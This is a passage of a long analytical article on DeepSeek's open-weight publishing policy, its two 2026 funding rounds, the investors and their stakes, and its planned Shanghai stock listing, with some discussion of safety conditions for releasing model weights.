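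Nobody has published an estimate of the revenue DeepSeek loses to other hosts, but it is probably much smaller than what those hosts earn, because some of their customers would never have bought from DeepSeek. Sacra says that buyers such as Hebbia, an American company that makes AI software for finance, want models of this kind without sending data to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, such customers would probably choose another open model. ByteDance's subscription is more of a threat, because the Chinese developers who buy it could easily use DeepSeek's API instead.

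Investors had also asked whether Tencent, with its much larger audience, would take DeepSeek's chatbot users by offering them the same model. Liang said he had seen no such conflict in a year. DeepSeek did lose users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao overtook it in China and reached more than 157 million monthly users, and a meaningful share of those who left DeepSeek went to Doubao, according to Sacra. But Doubao runs on ByteDance's own models, so keeping DeepSeek's weights private would probably not have stopped those users from leaving.

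Harness, DeepSeek's agent application, is free software that can bring in paid work. Anyone may run it, and its reported 1.54 million daily users are only those who connect to DeepSeek's own servers. If they all paid off-peak list prices and their work resembled the example task, their 92 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $1.2 million, or $450 million a year. It is unclear how much of that use is paid, so actual revenue may be much lower.

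Other developers have written about 35,000 plugins that add tools and ways of working to Harness. DeepSeek plans a marketplace for the plugins and wants to give the developers free tokens. The plugins make Harness more useful at little cost to DeepSeek, and more use means more requests to its servers.

### Liang's case for publishing

Liang described open source as a matter of culture and soft power long before he raised outside money, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a January 2025 Reuters profile carried by Fidelity. In the May 20 transcript, he also makes a business case for it in response to many questions from investors.

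In the full Chinese transcript, Liang says that open source and profit used to conflict because a software company might have a market of only a few billion dollars a year, and giving its product away might leave it with a few tens or hundreds of millions. He says AI could one day account for 10% of GDP, and he thinks other people would find ways to stop any company that tried to keep all of that. He concludes that a company needs some way to limit its own gains, which he calls restraint. Publishing the models is part of this restraint.

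Liang argued that restraint helps DeepSeek in two ways. First, it makes the staff proud of their work and holds the team together. He recalled that many employees cheered in the company's group chat when DeepSeek cut the price of one model by three-quarters, and he said open source had the same effect. Second, it helps DeepSeek avoid making enemies. Liang said he did not want to become a rival of any internet company, large or small, and would help even Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's results. He concluded that a stable team and less resistance improve the odds of reaching artificial general intelligence, which he values more than a larger market share.

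The argument about staff is plausible, since researchers generally like it when others use their work. But publishing also helps recruiters find DeepSeek's best people, whose names are on its papers. Guo Daya, who worked on R1, left for ByteDance even though Liang describes ByteDance's models as closed.

The argument about enemies is weaker, because a laboratory that sells its models is unlikely to welcome a free one of similar quality, even if the motive is generous. Later in the meeting, Liang said that not everyone wanted DeepSeek to succeed, because it had harmed many others' interests, according to *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*.

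Liang also said that DeepSeek had not earned less because of open source. Koutian Wu, who annotated the transcript, objects that nobody can know what DeepSeek would have earned with closed models. Wu adds that open models help break other companies' monopolies but also make DeepSeek easier to replace.

Publishing weights probably helps Chinese chipmakers too, though Liang did not use this as an argument for open weights when he discussed domestic chips. Huawei can adapt its software to a model more easily when it has the weights. DeepSeek has also published some of the low-level programs that make its models fast, including FlashMLA and DeepGEMM. Sacra thinks these programs could become a standard starting point for companies that build AI systems on Chinese chips.

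One remark in the edited transcript seems to contradict all of this. After explaining that a company can give something up to gain something else, Liang appears to say that "not open-sourcing is the same" and calls it a concession. Wu suspects a transcription error, and the full Chinese text supports this because the sentence there has no "not". Liang adds that the concession pleases employees, competitors and the public, which makes sense only if he means publishing the models.

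### What Liang promised

Liang said DeepSeek would keep publishing models, but was less definite about the best ones. In the Chinese text, he says the strongest model "may" also be open. Reuters used "likely" in its report, which The Standard ran as *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

Liang was firmer when asked whether the published model was the same as the one DeepSeek ran for its own customers. He said it was, and that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model and keep a better one for its own service. Without that commitment, a company could call itself open while publishing only models that nobody would pay for. Outsiders can partly check the promise by running the published weights and comparing the answers with those from DeepSeek's API. This would reveal a large difference in quality, but a small one could come from different settings or software.

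DeepSeek could keep the promise and still withhold its strongest model. Liang told investors that the company builds its models primarily to help its own researchers develop the next version. If it used its strongest model only for that purpose, the published model would still be the same as the one customers used.

Liang's remark at a private meeting is also not binding. He probably said something close to what the transcript records, since Fortune reported that he suspended the second funding round in July partly because he was frustrated by online reports about his comments. But the investors have too few votes to hold him to it, and the developers who rely on his models were not at the meeting.

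### Would investors gain if DeepSeek stopped publishing?

Investors who valued DeepSeek at $52 billion in June need it to earn far more than it does now. An annual profit of 5% of that valuation would be $2.6 billion, more than two and a half times DeepSeek's annualized revenue in September. If other companies can sell the same models, DeepSeek will have trouble raising prices enough to make that profit. Keeping the next model's weights private would stop other companies from selling it.

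Withholding a model's weights would be profitable for DeepSeek only if the model were clearly better than the open ones. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025 and of the much larger Kimi K3 a year later, and American companies can use its models through Fireworks AI, Together AI and Amazon's cloud service. Z.ai also publishes strong models for programming. If DeepSeek alone stopped publishing weights, customers who want to choose their own host could switch to Moonshot's or Z.ai's models.

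A closed model would also be harder for competitors to copy, although they could still train on its answers. DeepSeek may have done this itself. According to Sacra, The Information reported in October that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop an update of V4.1-Flash. Sacra notes that the report is unconfirmed. Liang said he worried less about other companies taking DeepSeek's business than about their running its models badly.

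The investors do not all have the same interest in whether DeepSeek keeps publishing its models. A fund that owns only a stake in DeepSeek might gain from exclusive models. If new models were exclusive, Tencent, which also uses DeepSeek's models in its own products, would lose free access to them.

An investor asked Liang how he would balance research against the wishes of future public shareholders. "We want it all," he replied, in The Low Down's translation. He expected API sales to business customers to give the company a commercial base while research continued. For now he can overrule any investor, so only he or the government could decide to stop publishing model weights.

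### What DeepSeek has published since June

DeepSeek has hardly changed how it publishes its models since it took outside money. The table starts with the April release, the last major one before the first funding round.

| Release | Date in 2026 | What DeepSeek published |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro and V4-Flash | 24 April | Weights, on the same day as the API |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 30–31 July | Weights, with a module that speeds up answers |
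| V4.1-Flash | 9–10 September | Weights and a technical report, at launch |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October | Updated weights |
| Harness | by late September | The application itself, as open-source software |
| Software for Huawei's Ascend chips | 1 December | Code for running trained models |

DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731 and V4.1-Flash under the MIT License, the same license it used for the April models, according to its documentation and The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

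Other companies could also start using the July model quickly. Nvidia's model catalogue dates the weights to 30 July and Nvidia's trial service for the model to 17 August, 18 days later.

The extra module in that release is good evidence that DeepSeek was not keeping its cost savings to itself. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains that a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all at once. This is faster than producing one token at a time. DeepSeek could have left the module out if it had wanted to publish a good model but make it harder for others to host efficiently.

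DeepSeek also published the weights for its October update. This is a smaller but useful test, because a company can easily publish a model at launch and then improve only its own copy. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* guide for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, now recommends the updated version.

Nothing in these releases suggests that DeepSeek sold a better model than it published. But every model it released from July to October belongs to the smaller Flash line. In September DeepSeek said a V4.1-Pro was still to come. Publishing a new flagship would be stronger evidence that outside money has not changed its policy.

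### Why other companies stopped publishing

OpenAI is the closest precedent for a research laboratory becoming less open after taking outside money. In 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for months because it feared misuse. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and in 2020 it received an exclusive license to GPT-3, which other customers could use only through OpenAI's API. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left technical details out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. Money, competition and safety all favored less openness, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

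Meta and Alibaba already had public shareholders when they began publishing their models, so having outside investors cannot by itself explain why they later became more cautious.

A founder's control does not guarantee that a company will keep publishing its models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls most of its votes, much as Liang controls DeepSeek's, and in mid-2024 he was one of the best-known advocates of open models. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

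In 2025 Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models but offered the largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its own services, probably to attract customers to its large cloud business. DeepSeek could similarly publish its Flash models and keep a larger one unpublished, but under Liang's promise it could not sell access to the larger one.

### Safety as a reason to hold models back

The risk policy of 3 December, which sets safety conditions for publishing DeepSeek's most capable weights, is the clearest sign so far that the company might withhold a model. At a four-hour meeting in May, Liang had told investors that he saw no benefit in closed models. The dangers of artificial general intelligence never came up at that meeting, according to ChinaTalk.

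Such conditions make sense for a model that is good at breaking into computers, as Anthropic's Mythos is. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and block the people who make them. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and users can train the model further to remove its safeguards. These risks are a good reason for caution whoever owns the company, and nothing suggests that investors asked for the policy.

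However, DeepSeek could also use safety as an excuse for a commercial decision. If another laboratory has already published an equally capable model, withholding DeepSeek's own would do little for safety but could still protect the company's revenue.

DeepSeek's most important decision about whether to publish a model may come in 2027. Liang told investors that, if all went well, DeepSeek could start training a model with about 150 billion active weights per token by the end of 2026. That is three times as many as V4-Pro uses. Other hosts would find such a model harder to run cheaply, so publishing it might cost DeepSeek less revenue than publishing a small one. But the larger model would also have cost far more to develop, and if it is as capable as Liang hopes, it is more likely to fall under the safety conditions.

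## The second round and the planned stock market listing

DeepSeek went back to investors within a month of closing its first round. Jiang (2026) reported in *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* that the company was in talks in mid-July at a pre-money valuation of about $70 billion. One of Jiang's sources said the talks came so soon because the June round had admitted only a few selected backers and others still wanted to invest.

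字母榜 reported that DeepSeek would spend the money on a data centre and more AI chips, and cited foreign reports that the company was designing its own chip to depend less on Nvidia. The column estimated that developing such a chip with Chinese manufacturing technology would cost about 3 billion yuan, and that the total could pass 10 billion including production and data centres.

### From 50 billion to 105.5 billion yuan

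By late July some investors expected to sign within days. Then the May 20 transcript spread online, and DeepSeek told them verbally that the signing was paused, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The article's sources attributed the pause partly to Liang's frustration with online reports of his remarks.

The pause did not visibly harm DeepSeek. Chengyan, the partnership that now holds the second round's shares, dates from August, according to Yicai. By the end of that month, the talks were moving quickly again. The target had started at 50 billion yuan. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Financing Reaches 100 Billion Yuan After Fundraising Goal Rises* (2026) reported that it later rose from 80 billion to 100 billion before the round closed. The final figure was about 105.5 billion. DeepSeek probably had time to wait, since a company about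 to run out of money would have been unlikely to suspend such a deal over a leak.

The reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan is post-money, but the company register implies a slightly lower figure. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, according to IT之家, so the new shares make up 17.43% of the company. If investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for them, DeepSeek was worth about 605.5 billion post-money and 500 billion pre-money. It is unclear why the press reports are 10 billion higher, but the two sides may well have agreed on 500 billion. At that pre-money valuation, a share cost about 42% more than in June.

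The register also lists contributions of only 3.44 billion yuan to Chengyan. That sum is nominal and unrelated to the price. It equals 1,000 yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital that the partnership holds.

### Who invested

The partners' percentages in the table come from *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), an article in the Shanghai financial newspaper 科创板日报. The table converts them to yuan by assuming that Tencent's percentage corresponds to the 10 billion yuan it reportedly paid. The last column shows each investor's stake in DeepSeek after the round.

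| Investor | Billions of yuan | Share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 1.7% |
| CATL's funds | 10 | 1.7% |
| China Mobile, a state telecoms company | 8 | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities, a state-backed investment bank | 8 | 1.3% |
| Monolith | 7.5 | 1.2% |
| A fund linked to the state insurer China Life | 5 | 0.8% |
| Boyu, CPE, IDG, Loyal Valley, Shixiang and Shixi, all investment firms | about 3.5 each | 0.6% each |
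| China Telecom, vivo (phones), Midea (appliances), Meituan (deliveries), Gaorong and Legend Capital | 3 each | 0.5% each |
| Luxshare (electronics) | 2.9 | 0.5% |
| NetEase | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| Nine smaller partners | 11.7 together | 1.9% together |
| State AI fund | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| Whole round | 105.5 | 17.4% |

The smaller partners include the carmaker Geely, the social network Xiaohongshu, the memory-chip designer GigaDevice and a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Press reports also name the memory-chip maker CXMT, which is not one of the 31 partners. It may have invested through a fund, since 科创板日报 reports that some industrial companies had to do so. Monolith's fund alone had money from 13 listed companies, including a bubble-tea chain, a gold miner and a developer of AI chips.

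Technology companies supplied 41.9% of the money, state investors 27% and venture capital 26.5%, according to 钛媒体. That comes to roughly 44 billion, 28.5 billion and 28 billion yuan, respectively. State investors received about 4.7% of DeepSeek, based on the post-money valuation. In June they had supplied only 2% of the money, for about 0.3% of the company.

The state AI fund also appears to have bought shares directly again. It is not a partner in Chengyan, but DeepSeek issued slightly more registered capital than Chengyan received. The remaining 32,237 yuan of registered capital would have cost about 980 million yuan at the round's price, which is what the fund paid in June. 东方财富网 reported that the fund had again put in about 1 billion yuan.

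字母榜 suggested in July that DeepSeek wanted a second round partly to bring in more state funds before listing. The rise from 2% to 27% fits that theory. But China Mobile and China Telecom also sell cloud services, so they could have commercial reasons to own part of a company whose models their customers use.

### Which of the June terms came back

The investors again gave up their votes, as 郑 reported. Liang's firm Chengce manages both Chengyan and the partnership from June. Liang personally left Chengyan's list of partners when the investors joined, but he lost no control by doing so. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) presents his exit as separating his stake from theirs.

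DeepSeek also kept control over who could invest. Several funds competed to bring in one backer, but DeepSeek rejected it after seeing its name on a list, according to 科创板日报. Investors who asked for better terms mostly heard that there was nothing to negotiate, and they received little information about the company. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Another prospective investor calculated the after-tax return and decided to wait. Investors from the first round had priority, as DeepSeek had reportedly promised them in June.

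Reports on the second round do not mention a five-year lock-up, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek repeated that term.

Outside investors now own 24.7% of DeepSeek, up from 8.8% in July. Liang controls about 99.6% of the votes, and IT之家 cites an estimate that he owns 67.42% of the company directly and indirectly. An April estimate put his stake at 84.3%, which dilution alone would have reduced to about 63.5%, so the two estimates must be based on different figures for his share of the older partnership.

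### Why DeepSeek doubled the round

钛媒体 attributes the larger target to the rising price of Nvidia servers and the wish for a reserve in case the AI boom ends.

Higher server prices could account for the whole increase or only a quarter of it, depending on the price DeepSeek assumed when it set the first target. 钛媒体 reports that the price per server rose from 15 million to 19 million yuan, which would turn a budget of 50 billion yuan into 63 billion. If DeepSeek had instead planned with June's price of 8 million, the same servers would have cost almost 119 billion by October.

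The reserve makes sense because MiniMax and Zhipu lost much of their market value after their early investors were allowed to sell shares in the summer. A share price can fall because many holders sell at once, so these losses alone do not show that the boom is ending. But DeepSeek would have seen from them that a high valuation may not be available later. High-Flyer was also losing money at the time, so Liang had less money to draw on.

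A reserve fits poorly with Liang's remark in May that he would rather hold chips than cash. He may have changed his mind, or DeepSeek may have had trouble finding enough chips to buy. Strong demand from investors probably also mattered. Yicai Global attributes the first increase in the target to it, and a company can raise a reserve most cheaply when investors are competing to invest.

The second round, like the one in June, relied mainly on outside investors. They supplied 61% of the money in June and apparently all of it in October, since the partners and the AI fund account for every new share. Liang's 20 billion yuan is the last reported payment from either him or High-Flyer.

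DeepSeek can survive without new investors, but its current plans probably require them. If it kept to its planned 20 billion yuan a year for chips, the money from the two rounds would last nearly eight years, but it will probably spend more. A one-gigawatt data centre and much larger models would use up the money far sooner, and High-Flyer could not replace it.

### The plan to list in Shanghai

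DeepSeek intends to file its prospectus around the end of 2026 and list in 2027, according to Yicai. 字母榜 reported in July that the filing could slip into early 2027 if the accounts are late. DeepSeek's first finance chief, Yan Wentao, started in late September after working as a partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse.

A person with knowledge of the matter confirmed that CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing, according to a newspaper report that 郑 relays. CITIC will help to price the shares and check the prospectus. It also invested about 8 billion yuan in the second round, so it stands to gain from a high share price as well as from its fees.

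Shanghai is the usual choice for a company China regards as a national champion, Gordon explains. A listing there gives access to Chinese savings, including those of small investors, while Hong Kong attracts more foreign money. Chinese regulators also treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one that needs their approval first, which can be difficult to get for a company in a strategic field. Since DeepSeek has largely kept foreign money out of its private rounds, it gives up little by choosing Shanghai.

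The Shanghai exchange made the plan easier on 17 June, two days after the first round reportedly closed, by publishing a guideline for developers of large AI models that want to use the STAR Market's "fifth standard". This route is for companies with strong technology and little income. According to 字母榜, an applicant doesn't need a profit or large revenue, but it must have at least one model in large-scale use and either lead in technology or play a leading part in a national AI project. The route suits DeepSeek well because the company is still losing money.

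Applicants must publish their number of users, how much customers use their models, where the models are used, and their download rankings in the main developer communities. They must also appear in recognised rankings of model quality. The download requirement gives DeepSeek a small reason to keep publishing its models' weights, at least until it lists, because nobody can download a closed model.

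The STAR Market also permits unequal voting rights. Under its listing rules, a founder who serves as a director may hold shares with up to ten votes each. Each of these shares carries only one vote on certain matters, such as changing the company's articles, merging the company or choosing its auditor.

No report says DeepSeek plans to issue such shares, and Liang does not need them at first. If the public bought new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, he would still control about 90% of the votes through his own holdings and the partnerships. But if the private investors later took their shares out of the partnerships and voted them themselves, he would have about 68%, barely above the two thirds needed to change the articles. Another sale of shares could then take him below that threshold.

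### When the investors could sell

东方财富网 reports that the investors' five-year lock-up from June lasts until 2031 unless DeepSeek lists earlier. A listing in 2027 would then release them after about a year.

Investors would still be unable to sell their shares immediately after a listing. Under a 2021 rule from China's securities regulator, anyone who buys shares in the 12 months before a company applies to list must hold them for 36 months from the purchase. If DeepSeek applies by early 2027, the rule would cover both rounds and prevent sales until the second half of 2029. It would also apply to the state AI fund, although the fund's June contract has no lock-up.

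The exchange also bars a controlling shareholder from selling for three years after a listing. If it treats the two partnerships as part of Liang's holding, their investors may have to wait until 2030 to sell.

Outside investors own almost a quarter of DeepSeek, which may be more than twice what the public buys in the listing. If many of them sold as soon as these restrictions ended, DeepSeek's share price could fall, as MiniMax's and Zhipu's did.

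### What public shareholders could change

Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek could serve both research and the stock market, and could fall back on API sales if technical progress stopped. According to Momentum Works' translation, he added that many great companies had pursued something beyond profit and done better business because of it.

With annualized revenue of $1 billion, DeepSeek can probably do both for now. If it stopped improving its models, API sales could still support a listed company, but shareholders would fare much worse than the company itself. At the API's reported margin, that revenue leaves about $830 million before the costs of research, salaries and free users. Investors valued DeepSeek at about $90 billion in October, more than 100 times that amount. If the market paid only 20 times, the company would be worth less than $17 billion, which is less than a fifth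 of the October valuation.

Shareholders therefore need DeepSeek to grow enormously, and they may disagree with Liang about how. He wants to spend on research that will take years to produce results. A company listed in Shanghai has to report every quarter, and DeepSeek's first reports are likely to look bad even if sales rise. The cost of many of the machines it bought in 2026 will start to reduce its reported profit in 2027, just as its accounts become public.

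*DeepSeek完成工商变更新增31家合伙人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, argues that the pressure has already begun and that DeepSeek has put value for money and commercial products first since it began raising outside money. On 13 November the company opened its search, document-reading and speech tools to other developers and began charging separately for some of them. V4.1-Flash was 14th in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking in late October, while R1 had been second in an earlier one.

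This evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge for web search, so the new fees are not unusual. The fall in the ranking comes from comparing a small, cheap model with one that was once DeepSeek's best, and DeepSeek has not yet released the larger V4.1-Pro. Competition and a shortage of chips could have led to the same decisions even if Liang were the sole owner.

Public shareholders would have little chance of changing these decisions by voting, but unlike the private investors, they could block a large enough deal between DeepSeek and High-Flyer. Liang controls both companies, which have shared computers in the past. In a listed Chinese company, a shareholder with an interest in a transaction must abstain when the others vote on it, so Liang's 90% of the votes would not count.

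The share price would probably influence Liang more than any vote. DeepSeek's employees will compare their stock options with it every day, and some may leave if it falls. Many small investors in China already resent High-Flyer, and would have a new complaint if they lost money on DeepSeek. State investors have put in about 28.5 billion yuan since Liang told the May meeting that "the government won't give me a single cent", and they will have to explain their losses if the price collapses.

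None of this can force Liang to cut research while DeepSeek has money in the bank. The pressure would become serious if the company had to sell more shares after their price fell, because it would have to sell a larger stake to buy the same number of chips. The reserve from the second round makes that less likely in the first years after the listing.
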